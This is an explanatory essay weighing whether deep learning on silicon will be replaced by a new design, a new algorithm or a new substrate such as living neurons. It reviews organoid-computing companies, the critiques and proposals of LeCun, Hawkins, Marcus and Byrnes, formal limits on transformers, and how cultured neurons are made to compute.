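# Will AI be replaced by biological computing or another new paradigm? The arguments, the record and the forecasts

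## What the prediction says and the three things it can mean

Nearly all of today's artificial intelligence (AI) uses one method, deep learning, and runs on one kind of machine, the digital silicon chip. Some researchers and companies predict that something based on radically different principles will replace this combination. In the boldest version of the prediction, living cells will do the computing. *Living computers* (Kurtys, 2026) describes the Swiss company FinalSpark's goal as using living neurons "instead of transistors". FinalSpark's co-founder Fred Jordan foresees a whole industry "moving from digital to biology for processing information" (Full Tech Ahead, *Cutting Energy Costs with Biological Computing Tech*, podcast episode). Cortical Labs, a start-up in Melbourne, once described its work on its website as "replacing decades of algorithms with millions of years of evolution"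 (quoted in TechHQ, *Organoid intelligence*, 2023).

Statements like these tend to conflate three claims: that AI will get a new design, that it will get a new way of learning, and that it will get a new physical basis. Any one could come true without the others.

### The terms

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the results and passes a number on. Deep learning means training networks with many layers of such units. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output lies from the desired one, and works out for every weight which small change would reduce the error. Then it makes that change:

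w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here w is one weight, L is the error and η is a small step size. The program repeats this over enormous numbers of examples.

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, is one design for such a network. Its central operation, attention, computes how much each piece of a text should count in interpreting the others. A large language model (LLM) is a very large network, usually a transformer, that engineers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Scaling means improving a system by giving it more computing power, data and weights without changing its basic design.

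The substrate is the physical material that does the computing. Software on digital machines hardly depends on it, because an engineer can copy a network's weights from one chip to another and have the same network. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls such a model "immortal" for that reason. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) contrasts it with a machine that saves energy by exploiting the quirks of one piece of analog hardware. The software on such a machine could not be separated from its hardware.

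Biological computing, also called wetware computing, uses living cells or biological molecules to compute. Some groups use bacteria or fungi. The companies that talk about AI mostly grow human neurons from stem cells and connect them to electrodes, which stimulate the cells and record their activity. The neurons can form a flat layer or an organoid, a small three-dimensional tissue.

Neuromorphic hardware consists of electronic chips that imitate features of neurons. It contains no living cells, but it is easy to confuse with biological computing because journalists describe both as brain-like. *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* gives as examples IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, which place memory and computation together and fire only when an event occurs.

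### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that AI needs a new paradigm may mean only a new design or training method within deep learning. The successor would still be a many-layered network that runs on the same chips and learns by adjusting its weights to reduce an error, but it would not be an LLM, or not a transformer.

The prediction can also mean a new learning algorithm that runs on digital chips. A brain-like algorithm might adjust each connection using only the activity of the two neurons it joins, without computing an error for the whole network. A neurosymbolic system would combine neural networks with explicit symbols and logical rules. Either would greatly change how programmers build AI without requiring chip factories to change what they make.

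The speaker may also mean a new substrate. This isn't necessarily the most radical of the three meanings, because AI can move to new hardware and keep the same method. Optical processors, for example, compute with light. According to GESDA's *Unconventional Computing*, a survey of future technologies by a Geneva foundation, they are very efficient at matrix multiplication, a central operation in deep learning. If they took over, AI would still use deep learning. Neuromorphic chips are harder to classify because they are still made of silicon but their circuits work differently. GESDA expects engineers to adapt deep-learning models to these chips to save energy, which would again leave the method largely in place.

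A programmer can read and set every weight on a digital chip, but nobody can do this with living neurons in a dish, and the cells keep firing even without input. Jordan told Spichak (2026), in *Biocomputing*, that mastering training is the field's biggest challenge. The prediction that living neurons will run AI therefore depends on both the neurons and a new learning algorithm working.

### How recent an ancestor?

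"New paradigm" can therefore cover anything from a modest redesign to a different kind of matter. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), arranges the discoveries behind LLMs as a family tree, which is one way to measure how far a new paradigm is from the current one. The dates and names in the table are his, and each entry has a short explanation.

| Date | Discovery | What it is |
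|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Neural networks | Simple artificial units with adjustable connections |
| 1967 | Multi-layer perceptron | Several layers of units, each feeding the next |
| 2010 | Modern deep learning | Many layers, with far more data and computing power |
| 2017 | Transformer, LLM | Networks built on attention, then large text predictors |
| 2022 | RLHF, chatbots | Reinforcement learning from human feedback: people compare answers, and training favours the kind they prefer |
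| 2024 | Chain of thought, test-time compute | The model writes out intermediate steps and so spends more computation on a hard question |

The dates are rough, and the last two mark when a technique reached widely used products, some years after researchers first described it. The tree also leaves out branches of AI research that led elsewhere. But it replaces a vague question with one that has a definite answer: what is the latest ancestor that a future AI would share with today's LLMs?

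Alexander asks this about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work. As Alexander reads him, Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may well come from deep learning but not from LLMs. The common ancestor would then sit at 2010 on the tree, and LeCun's claim would be about design. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of LLMs, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. That AGI would have two parents, only one of them on the tree, and would count as a new algorithm. Alexander also uses the tree to estimate when a shift of a given size might come.

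A culture of living neurons isn't on the list. Every entry is a method that a programmer can write as software, and cells don't descend from any of them. They resemble only the oldest entry, artificial neural networks, whose inventors took the idea from the brain. Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one and is generally intelligent. That is a reason to keep using neural networks, but not to build them from living cells, and he considers deep learning a reasonable way to emulate the brain's learning on computer hardware.

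### Why evidence for a new design is not evidence for a new substrate

If LLMs stop improving, the case for living neurons gets stronger, but perhaps not by much. Suppose someone starts with these invented odds on what will reach AGI first: 50% for LLMs of the present design, 35% for a new design within deep learning, 12% for a new algorithm on digital chips and 3% for a new substrate, such as living neurons. If LLMs turn out to be unable to reach AGI, the other odds double to 70%, 24% and 6%, so a new substrate is still unlikely. If a new deep-learning design then looks promising on the same chips, the odds of a new substrate fall again, because there is less need for one.

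This calculation assumes that the failure of LLMs fits all the remaining options equally well. That may not be true, depending on why they failed. If progress stopped because the world could not supply enough electricity, hardware that uses less power would gain more than its proportional share of the probability. If it stopped because models needed too many examples to learn from, the learning algorithm could be at fault, and a better one might run on silicon.

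The brain's strengths raise the same difficulty. People learn from far less text than an LLM, and Cortical Labs claims that its neurons also learn from less data. This advantage could come from the cells themselves or from the procedure they follow, which can be copied. GESDA describes a future in which organoid experiments help scientists work out the algorithms behind learning and memory, opening new avenues for AI. In that case, organoid research would succeed, but its main contribution to AI would be software.

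### Who predicts a new substrate, and what "replaced" means to them

The main advocates of computing with living neurons are Cortical Labs, FinalSpark and organoid intelligence researchers. Smirnova, Hartung and colleagues (2023) wrote the research programme's manifesto, *Organoid intelligence (OI)*. Hollender (2023), in *Scientists unveil plan to create biocomputers powered by human brain cells*, quotes their promise of "unprecedented advances in computing speed" and gains in data and energy efficiency. These advocates and their allies do not all define success the same way.

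Living cells might be better than conventional computers at some particular task. Ángel Goñi-Moreno, who works with modified bacteria, calls this "cellular supremacy". In Scientific American's *These Living Computers Are Made from Human Neurons*, he gives the example of a bacterial computer that reports on the state of a lake from within the water. Even if it did this very well, it would not reduce demand for data centres.

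Biological processors might be cheaper to run. Jordan told Scientific American that FinalSpark wants AI that uses 100,000 times less energy than it takes to train leading generative models. But energy is only part of the cost, and a processor that needs feeding and dies after some months has expenses that a chip doesn't.

Or they might dominate the market, which is what "replaced" means in ordinary speech. The companies' claims here are more modest than their slogans. Cortical Labs uses the slogan "Think beyond silicon" on its website, yet the product it sells, the CL1, is a layer of neurons on a silicon chip. When the company and its partners showed a rack of 20 such units in Singapore in August 2026, the neuroscientist Rickie Patani, one of the partners, spoke of "a more efficient alternative to silicon". But in the same announcement by NUS Medicine (2026), the chief executive of Cortical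 Labs, Hon Weng Chong, said that biological computing "supplements AI in areas where data is sparse", which is not a claim that it will replace AI. TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* likewise interprets the company's plans as a bid for a niche, at least for now. GESDA imagines AI's technological basis shifting to neuromorphic chips within 25 years, but judges that living computers "remain distant".

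Finally, AGI might require a new substrate. The biologists Denis and Raymond Noble argue in *Water, not silicon, has to be the basis of true AI* that only liquid-based computation could reach human-like intelligence, because life depends on the random motion of molecules in water. This is the most vulnerable of the four positions, since a single silicon system with human-like intelligence would refute it. Even if it is correct, silicon could still dominate hardware sales for every purpose short of AGI.

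### From a vague sentence to a testable forecast

"I think in 10 years," Jordan told Spichak in May 2026, "biocomputers will be way more useful than quantum computers today." Unlike most predictions in this field, this one has a date, but it has no measure of usefulness. It also compares biocomputers with the quantum computers of 2026, so it could come true without biocomputers replacing any AI chips.

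To bear on replacement, the sentence needs one of the four meanings above. Lower running cost suits FinalSpark's stated aim, and a forecaster could write it like this:

> By 28 May 2036, a computer that relies on living neurons will match a digital system on a recognised AI task while using less electricity to complete it.

Resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true, have to close the loopholes:

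- The task comes from a list of public benchmarks that the forecaster fixes at the start, so that nobody can later choose one to flatter the cells.
- The digital rival is the most frugal system that reaches the same accuracy. Beating a large graphics processor at a simple video game would prove little, since a far smaller chip can play it too.
- Electricity means energy per completed task. A device that draws 25 watts for 100 seconds uses 2,500 joules; one that draws 500 watts for a single second uses 500.
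- The count covers the whole installation, including life support and the controlling computer.
- The same set-up without living cells has to fail the task. Otherwise the surrounding software may be doing the work.
- An independent laboratory repeats the result with freshly grown neurons and publishes it before the deadline. If none does, the forecast is false.

The rule about the whole installation makes a large difference. Stan (2026), in *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating*, reports the company's figures of about 25 watts per CL1, which would come to 500 watts for 20 units, and 800 to 1,000 watts for a full rack. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) explains that the rack figure includes the equipment that keeps the cells alive. Enrico Begey, who works with a CL1 in Milan, makes a looser comparison, between a whole machine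 and a piece of tissue, when he says in IO+'s *No chips, but living cells* (2026) that a conventional AI set-up consumes hundreds of watts where an organoid may need a few microwatts.

Repetition matters because living material varies. Begey's colleague Linda Ottoboni points out that 96 organoids grown under identical conditions will all differ slightly. A criterion based on the number of neurons would also be unreliable, because sources disagree on how many a CL1 contains. IO+ gives about 800,000 and TechSpot around 200,000.

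According to IO+, as of August 2026 nobody had published a benchmark that would allow even a first comparison between the Singapore rack and ordinary servers. If the forecast came true, it would show that living neurons can be more efficient at one task. Forecasting market dominance would require a separate question, such as whether more than half of the world's spending on AI computing goes to machines that compute with living cells.

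Press estimates of the timing are much vaguer. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* described the technology as "years or decades away from challenging mainstream technology". The caution is sensible, but the estimate would fit a challenge in either 2029 or 2060, and "challenging" could mean any of the things that "replaced" can mean.

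## Why some researchers expect deep learning to be replaced

The best-known arguments that AI needs a new paradigm come from Yann LeCun, Jeff Hawkins, Gary Marcus and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who object to how current systems learn or the form in which they store what they learn. All four expect the solution to run on digital machines rather than living cells. Byrnes and Hawkins take the brain as their model, but they only want to copy its algorithm. Computer scientists have also proved that there are things LLMs cannot do, though people often cite these proofs as showing more than they do.

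### LeCun: predicting text does not give a model of the world

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to LLMs. His argument has two premises:

1. To act sensibly, a system has to predict what its actions will do. It needs a "world model".
2. LLMs learn by predicting text, and text contains only a small part of what there is to know about the physical world.

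Yann LeCun concludes that LLMs will not reach human-level intelligence, however large they grow. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he defines a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A machine with such a model can predict the results of possible actions before it acts.

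LeCun supports the second premise by comparing an LLM with a child. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he says that a four-year-old has taken in as much data through sight as the biggest LLM has from text, and that a blind child takes in as much through touch. In his talks, he calculates that about 16,000 waking hours at 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves gives roughly 10¹⁴ bytes. The training data for an LLM, at 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) of about 3 bytes each, is nearly the same size.

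The totals match, but a byte of vision is less informative than a byte of text, because what the eye sees hardly changes from one moment to the next, while a written sentence condenses something a person thought worth recording. The example of blind children also weakens the argument, since they grow up fully intelligent even though touch carries much less data than sight.

LeCun kept to his position throughout 2026. In Annelies Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, he agrees that current models are useful and have a market, and denies only that they lead to human-level intelligence. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that at a Paris summit in July he acknowledged that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code, but called them "completely useless" on real signals such as industrial video. In September he told students at Sciences Po that the technology was not a viable path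 to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). In The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), from October, he says LLMs succeed at coding and mathematics because these consist of predictable sequences, unlike most of the real world.

That concession matters because AI research consists largely of coding and mathematics. A system confined to those fields could still help design its own successor.

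The best reply to LeCun is that a network may have to model the world to predict text about it. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered this internal representation of the board, the network's next moves changed to match. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who joined Anthropic in March 2025, recalls in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) that around 2021 he shared LeCun's premise and was fairly certain that predicting the next word would never produce an internal world model. He says that LLMs went far past any limit he would have set.

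Othello, however, has 64 squares and a few fixed rules, so its board is much simpler to model than a kitchen. LeCun can point out that no robot yet learns household tasks as a ten-year-old does. The experiment refutes the claim that text prediction yields no world model at all, but it doesn't show whether the models that LLMs form are good enough to control a robot.

### How LeCun's alternative works

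LeCun proposes the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA, which learns about the world from video by predicting a compressed description of the next image rather than predicting it pixel by pixel. Most pixels depend on details that nobody could predict and that don't matter, such as the flicker of light on a surface.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, built a small and unusually simple version. It has two parts, an encoder and a predictor:

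z_t = enc(o_t)

ẑ_{t+1} = pred(z_t, a_t)

The encoder turns the image o_t into a description z_t, which is a short list of numbers. The predictor uses z_t and an action a_t, such as a movement of a robot arm, to predict the description of the next image, ẑ_{t+1}. The training program then encodes the actual next image, measures the squared distance between the predicted and actual descriptions, and adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce it.

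Left at that, training goes wrong. The encoder can make prediction perfect by giving every image the same description, which is useless. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it has been one of the main difficulties with JEPAs. Maes and colleagues add a penalty:

L = ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z)

Z is a batch of descriptions, and SIGReg measures how far they are from a normal distribution that spreads equally in all directions. It projects the descriptions onto 1,024 random lines and tests how closely the values along each line follow a normal distribution. A collapsed encoder gives every input the same description, so it receives a large penalty. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

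To use the trained model, an engineer gives it a picture of the present scene and a picture of the goal. A planning program generates many random action sequences, uses the predictor to compute where each would lead, and keeps those whose final description is closest to the goal's. It then generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. Because small prediction errors add up over a long plan, the robot carries out only the first few actions before the program replans from a new picture.

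The whole system has 15 million adjustable numbers, tiny by LLM standards, and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. Its encoder and predictor are both transformers. Scott Alexander's family tree placed the last common ancestor of LLMs and LeCun's approach at 2010, but this model and LLMs also share the transformer, which dates from 2017. The model has a new design and training goal, but it is still deep learning.

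### What JEPA achieved in 2026

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), also co-written by LeCun, addressed the weakness at long-range planning by stacking several JEPAs, each of which predicts further ahead than the one below. The top level makes a coarse plan, and the first state it predicts becomes the goal for the next level down. This repeats until the bottom level, which chooses the actual movements.

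They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot that has to cross a maze. The robot reached the goal in 18% of trials with a single-level planner and in 73% with a three-level planner, which also used less computation. The upper levels had kept the robot's position and dropped the pose of its legs, which changes too fast to predict far ahead. This makes planning easier, because a single-level planner counts a robot in the right place as still some way from the goal if its legs are in the wrong pose.

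The gains were uneven. Adding a fourth level lowered success in the maze to 63%. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the three-level version did poorly even with the most computation, probably because the training episodes were too short. In the manipulation tasks, the upper levels discarded little detail. Zhang and colleagues measured success only in simulation with a fixed camera. They also tested the method on recordings from real robots, but did not let it control one.

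Planning also takes a lot of computation. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up that tries to eliminate this computation, the standard planner starts with 25 to 800 candidate action sequences at each level and refines them over 30 to 90 rounds. It repeats this process after every ten steps in the environment.

Meta's earlier V-JEPA 2, a model of 1.2 billion parameters, did control physical robots. It learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot data, TuttoTech reports in *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026). Controlling robot arms in two laboratories where Meta had collected no training data, it completed 65% to 80% of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. These results are strong evidence that a model can learn something useful about acting by watching video. They're weak evidence that JEPA will overtake LLMs, because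 nobody has yet shown a JEPA that does the intellectual work LLMs do. AMI Labs is still in its research phase and has disclosed no product plans, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the Saudi newspaper Okaz in *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*.

### Hawkins: intelligence comes from sensing and moving

Jeff Hawkins, who founded the handheld-computer company Palm and later the brain-research company Numenta, agrees with LeCun that intelligence requires a model of the world, and adds that a system has to learn this model through movement. In his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he describes the neocortex, the outer sheet of the human brain, as about 150,000 similar columns. He proposes that each column learns models of whole objects. When a finger moves over a coffee cup, the columns that receive its signals track where on the cup the finger is and predict what it will feel next. Columns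 receiving input from different parts of the cup then "vote" on what the object is.

Hawkins argues that knowledge consists of features at locations, and that a learner can discover locations only by moving. Deep learning mostly trains networks on data that others have collected. He concludes that such networks lack the basis of real intelligence and that AI will have to adopt the brain's principles.

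A working program called Monty now implements his theory. It learns without adjusting weights to reduce an error across a whole network. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in simulation, Monty recognised household objects and their orientations by moving a sensor across their surfaces. It learned from few views and could add new objects without losing the old ones, which is difficult with ordinary networks. By the definitions used so far, Monty would be a new algorithm on digital chips. Recognising objects is a small part of intelligence, however. Hawkins believes the same principle extends to language and mathematics, but that remains an open question.

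V-JEPA 2 suggests a reply to Hawkins. It learned mostly from video and needed only about 62 hours of robot data to connect images with movement. If that holds more generally, he could be right that intelligence needs experience of movement and still be wrong about deep learning, since engineers can feed such experience to a deep network like any other data.

### Marcus: patterns need symbols

Gary Marcus's objection predates LLMs. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that people constantly reason with rules that contain variables, such as "the output is the same as the input", which holds for any input. He argued that standard neural networks learn only the patterns in their examples.

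His simplest demonstration trains a network to copy binary numbers but shows it only even ones, which end in 0. After seeing 0110 → 0110 and 1010 → 1010, a person expects 1011 → 1011, but the network answers 1010. This happens because the change to each weight depends on the input that passes through its connection. The last input was always 0, so training never adjusted the connections that lead from it. Training also made the last output always give 0.

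Marcus argues that general reasoning needs variables and that pattern learning does not reliably produce them. He concludes that AI must be neurosymbolic, with a symbolic system to apply the rules exactly and deep learning to do the rest.

Part of this has already happened. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) pairs a language model that suggests useful constructions with a symbolic program that logically derives their consequences. Many LLM products can also write and run code, and programming languages are symbolic systems. Marcus counts this as a victory in his essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). If he is right, the new paradigm arrived as a tool that LLMs use, without replacing them.

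There is also evidence against his premise. A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so it can learn to copy an item wherever it appears, which avoids the old network's particular failure. In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad while working in ordinary language, without a symbolic prover. The result shows that a network can get through long chains of careful reasoning without a separate logic engine, which critics of pure deep learning had good reason to doubt, although it doesn't show that the model applies rules as reliably as a calculator does.

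### Byrnes: the cortex as proof that a better algorithm exists

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, makes the most radical of these arguments. He sets it out in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), roughly as follows:

1. The human cortex is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across its surface, and it starts out knowing almost nothing.
2. Without any redesign, that algorithm let people invent farming, science and computers, none of which evolution prepared them for.
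3. No present AI can do the same. None can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year without human help, for example.
4. So there is a more powerful learning algorithm that AI researchers have not found.

He calls what they are missing a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and argues that it has to be fairly simple because the design of the brain fits into the genome. The size of the genome partly supports this. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes, while the weights of a large LLM fill hundreds of gigabytes or more, so evolution cannot have stored anything like a trained LLM in human DNA. But 750 megabytes could still hold a very complicated design, and neuroscientists disagree about how much structure the cortex has from birth.

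Byrnes then offers what he calls guesses about what would follow. Human-level AI that thinks at human speed would need about one consumer gaming GPU (a graphics processor), both to run and to train from scratch. Training would take a thousandth of the computation that went into LLMs in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². Ten of the H100 processors that AI companies use can perform about 10¹⁶ operations a second at their peak, so training would take about 23 days, compared with Byrnes's estimate of "a couple weeks".

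He also thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, it will take very little further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at figuring things out in nearly every field. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*. He argues that LLMs get their abilities by imitating human text, which brings them quickly to a useful level but makes it hard to go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go without studying human games. Most of the effort would go into reaching human-level understanding, and going beyond it would take little more.

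Byrnes expects such a system in "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, so as early as 2030. He finds the idea that "LLMs won't get there" worrying, though others sometimes find it reassuring, because he expects an abrupt change with little warning. He thinks the new paradigm will look like an obscure research topic until two years or less before superintelligence. Governments would have no giant data centre to monitor, and tens of thousands of groups could afford to build the system once they knew how.

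A commenter on the essay argues that the change would be more gradual. Researchers will find an inefficient version of a brain-like algorithm before an efficient one, and somebody will run it on an enormous cluster. It will probably also borrow from LLMs, since most methods improve when engineers add imitation of good examples. The commenter therefore expects a system that automates much of AI research to appear more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. LLMs also have a simple core that would fit into a 30-page guide, but they still took years of engineering.

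Byrnes answers that the transition would be slow only if some bottleneck took years to remove, and he sees no such bottleneck. But the history of technology supports the commenter's view. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that someone could have made years earlier, though he gives some counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases.

The cortex proves that learning as efficient as a human's is possible, but it doesn't show that the algorithm is close to discovery, that it will be simple once found, or that improved LLMs can't reach the same abilities less efficiently. Byrnes states his belief on the last point in the essay but says he won't argue for it there. He defends part of it elsewhere.

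### Can an LLM keep learning?

People keep learning throughout life, an ability researchers call continual learning. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed once training ends, and what it "learns" afterwards exists only in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* that training on human text cannot give LLMs this ability.

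In the discussion under that post, Byrnes imagines an LLM trained on text with every trace of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, removed. The LLM is then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions whose answers are not in the books. He predicts that it would fail.

His explanation is that a transformer produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can build only on the layers below. The concepts of linear algebra also build on one another, and nobody can understand eigenvectors before understanding matrix multiplication. If the chain of concepts is longer than the stack, the model runs out of layers before it can interpret the page.

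Byrnes thinks the intermediate steps that modern LLMs write down do not solve this. The model starts again at the bottom layer with the same weights for each new token, so its notes are as incomprehensible to it as the textbook was. A student who spends weeks with the book can understand both the book and her notes by the end, because her brain changes as she reads.

One commenter in the thread replies that notes can do more than that, because a model could write explanations suited to its own lower layers. On the next pass, those layers could process in one step what had taken many steps to work out. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, could train it to write such notes. Byrnes responds that a good textbook already contains explanations like these. The commenter also doubts that automating AI research would require new concepts as deep as linear algebra,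 since the relevant mathematics is already in the training data.

Nobody has run the experiment, as Byrnes acknowledges. He draws support from the billions that companies spend on training data and from reports that LLMs struggle with unusual private software. Those observations fit his theory, but they would also fit a weaker one, in which LLMs learn from context badly but are improving.

Another way around the problem is to change the weights. A commenter points to work that the Japanese company Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to the LLM's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as "real" continual learning. He also doubts that LLMs can invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights without outside help. When another commenter cited a new system for mathematics as evidence that they might,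 Byrnes noted that it relied on a program that checks proofs, and left the question open.

So Byrnes's argument is strongest against one kind of model, a standard transformer with frozen weights. One participant suggests letting the bottom layer take as input what the top layer computed for the previous token, which would remove the limit on depth. The resulting model would still use deep learning, and the change would be much smaller than the shift to a brain-like paradigm that Byrnes expects.

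### What the formal proofs establish

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved a formal version of the limit on depth. In a single pass, a transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays fixed and whose size grows only as a polynomial of the input's length, such as its square. Each gate checks whether enough of its inputs are on. Some simple step-by-step tasks probably lie outside this class. But *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), by the same researchers, proved that the limit disappears when the model may write intermediate steps. If the number of steps can grow as a polynomial of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

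Carlini's practical version of this answer is that an LLM does a bounded amount of computation per token but can use thousands of tokens on one problem. The theorem does not refute Byrnes, because it shows what some setting of the weights could do, not whether training would find it.

Other proofs concern hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination Is Inevitable*, define it as any difference between a model's output and the correct output. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century method. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as one that differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as one that differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list therefore gets at least one question wrong.

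The proof is valid, but it applies to every computable system, including a JEPA, a neurosymbolic program or a simulated brain, so it gives no reason to prefer any of them to an LLM. The "truth" in the proof is also an artificial function, constructed so that the models get it wrong, and nothing suggests that questions about medicine or law have this form.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove a result closer to practice, about the errors base models make on facts that follow no pattern, such as the birthdays of obscure people. A base model has learned to predict text and has had no further training. If 20% of those birthdays appear exactly once in its training data, it should get at least about 20% of them wrong. This is because it has learned to produce text that looks like its training data, and a plausible birthday looks the same whether it is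 true or false.

The proofs differ on whether a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Under Xu and colleagues' definition it can't, because "I don't know" differs from the correct answer and so counts as a hallucination, even though a model that admits ignorance hasn't made anything up in the ordinary sense. Kalai and colleagues say that abstaining does avoid the problem. They describe a system that looks up a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use. People face the same trade-off between making errors and not answering. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the hallucination that remains after further training to tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance and so reward guessing.

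The last group of proofs concerns how much computation attention requires. A transformer compares every token with every other, so a text of n tokens needs on the order of n² comparisons, and a text 100 times as long needs 10,000 times as many. *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (Keles, Wijewardena and Hegde, 2022) proves that no algorithm can compute attention substantially faster, even approximately, unless a widely believed conjecture about the difficulty of logic puzzles is false. *Fast Attention Requires Bounded Entries* (Alman and Song, 2023) shows that this difficulty begins only when the numbers that enter the calculation are large enough. Below that size, a good approximation takes hardly more than n steps.

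These results concern how much computation an LLM needs, and don't identify anything it couldn't do with enough computing power. They could favour a design that needs less computation, and researchers have proposed many that avoid full attention. But *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) showed under similar assumptions that some tasks, such as finding the most similar pair in a large set of documents, take about n² steps by any method. A new paradigm would also need about that many steps for those tasks.

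### Why an upper limit is hard to draw

Carlini notes that physics explains why taller towers and hot-air balloons will never reach the moon, but that no such law exists for LLMs. Critics have instead proposed a series of lines that LLMs would never cross, and have moved several of them. One was that a model can't outperform its training data, yet LLMs trained on chess games between weak players played at a higher level than any game in the data. Carlini grants that LLMs need far more data than people do, but he sees no reason why this should stop them from improving over the next few years.

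He advises critics to write down now what an LLM would have to do to change their minds. LeCun's argument does badly on this test when he leaves "understanding the world" undefined, but much better when he names a task, such as building a robot that matches a ten-year-old. Byrnes's linear algebra experiment does even better, because anyone with enough money could run it.

Carlini still believes that scaling will run into some fundamental obstacle, though he admits he has no idea what it is. He also describes how progress could stop without one. The American space programme landed people on the moon in 1969 and then lost much of its funding, though it had not reached any physical limit. If LLMs stalled for lack of funding, that would be weak evidence for LeCun's or Byrnes's views, since their own projects also depend on money and patience.

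Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, holds a view between the critics and those who expect scaling to be enough. In December 2025 he said that companies should scale current systems as far as they can, and that large models will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He guesses, however, that one or two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer will be necessary. He lists continual learning and long-term planning among the missing abilities, so he agrees with Byrnes and LeCun about much of what current systems lack.

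LeCun regards the LLM as a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, and Byrnes expects a different algorithm to overtake it from outside. Hassabis expects it to stay in place while engineers add to it. His position is harder to refute than the others, because almost any advance could count as one of the breakthroughs. But it fits the record of the arguments above rather well. Working JEPAs use transformers, symbolic tools have become add-ons to LLMs, and most of the proposed fixes for frozen weights start from a trained LLM. If this pattern continues, the companies that own the largest models and data centres would be well placed to build what comes next, whereas in Byrnes's scenario a small group with ten processors could overtake them.

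## What living neurons have done in laboratory experiments

LeCun, Hawkins, Marcus and Byrnes expect the next paradigm to run on digital machines, so the case for living neurons has to rest on what neurons have done in the laboratory. So far, cultured neurons have improved at a few simple tasks, such as moving a paddle towards a ball or turning towards a target. Much of the evidence comes from Cortical Labs, which also sells the equipment.

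### How researchers make a culture compute

Scientists take blood or skin cells from a donor, use chemical factors to turn them back into stem cells, and then turn the stem cells into neurons. They grow the neurons on a multielectrode array, a chip with a grid of tiny electrodes on its surface.

Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe the path from task to action with one formula:

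y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is the situation in the task, such as the position of a ball. The encoder e is a program that turns x into a pattern of electrical pulses, and the culture b responds by firing. The decoder d, another program, counts the spikes (single firings) in chosen areas of the chip and converts the counts into an action y. The computer then sends feedback, another pattern of pulses that depends on whether the action was good. If the feedback changes the connections between neurons in the right way, b changes and the next action is better.

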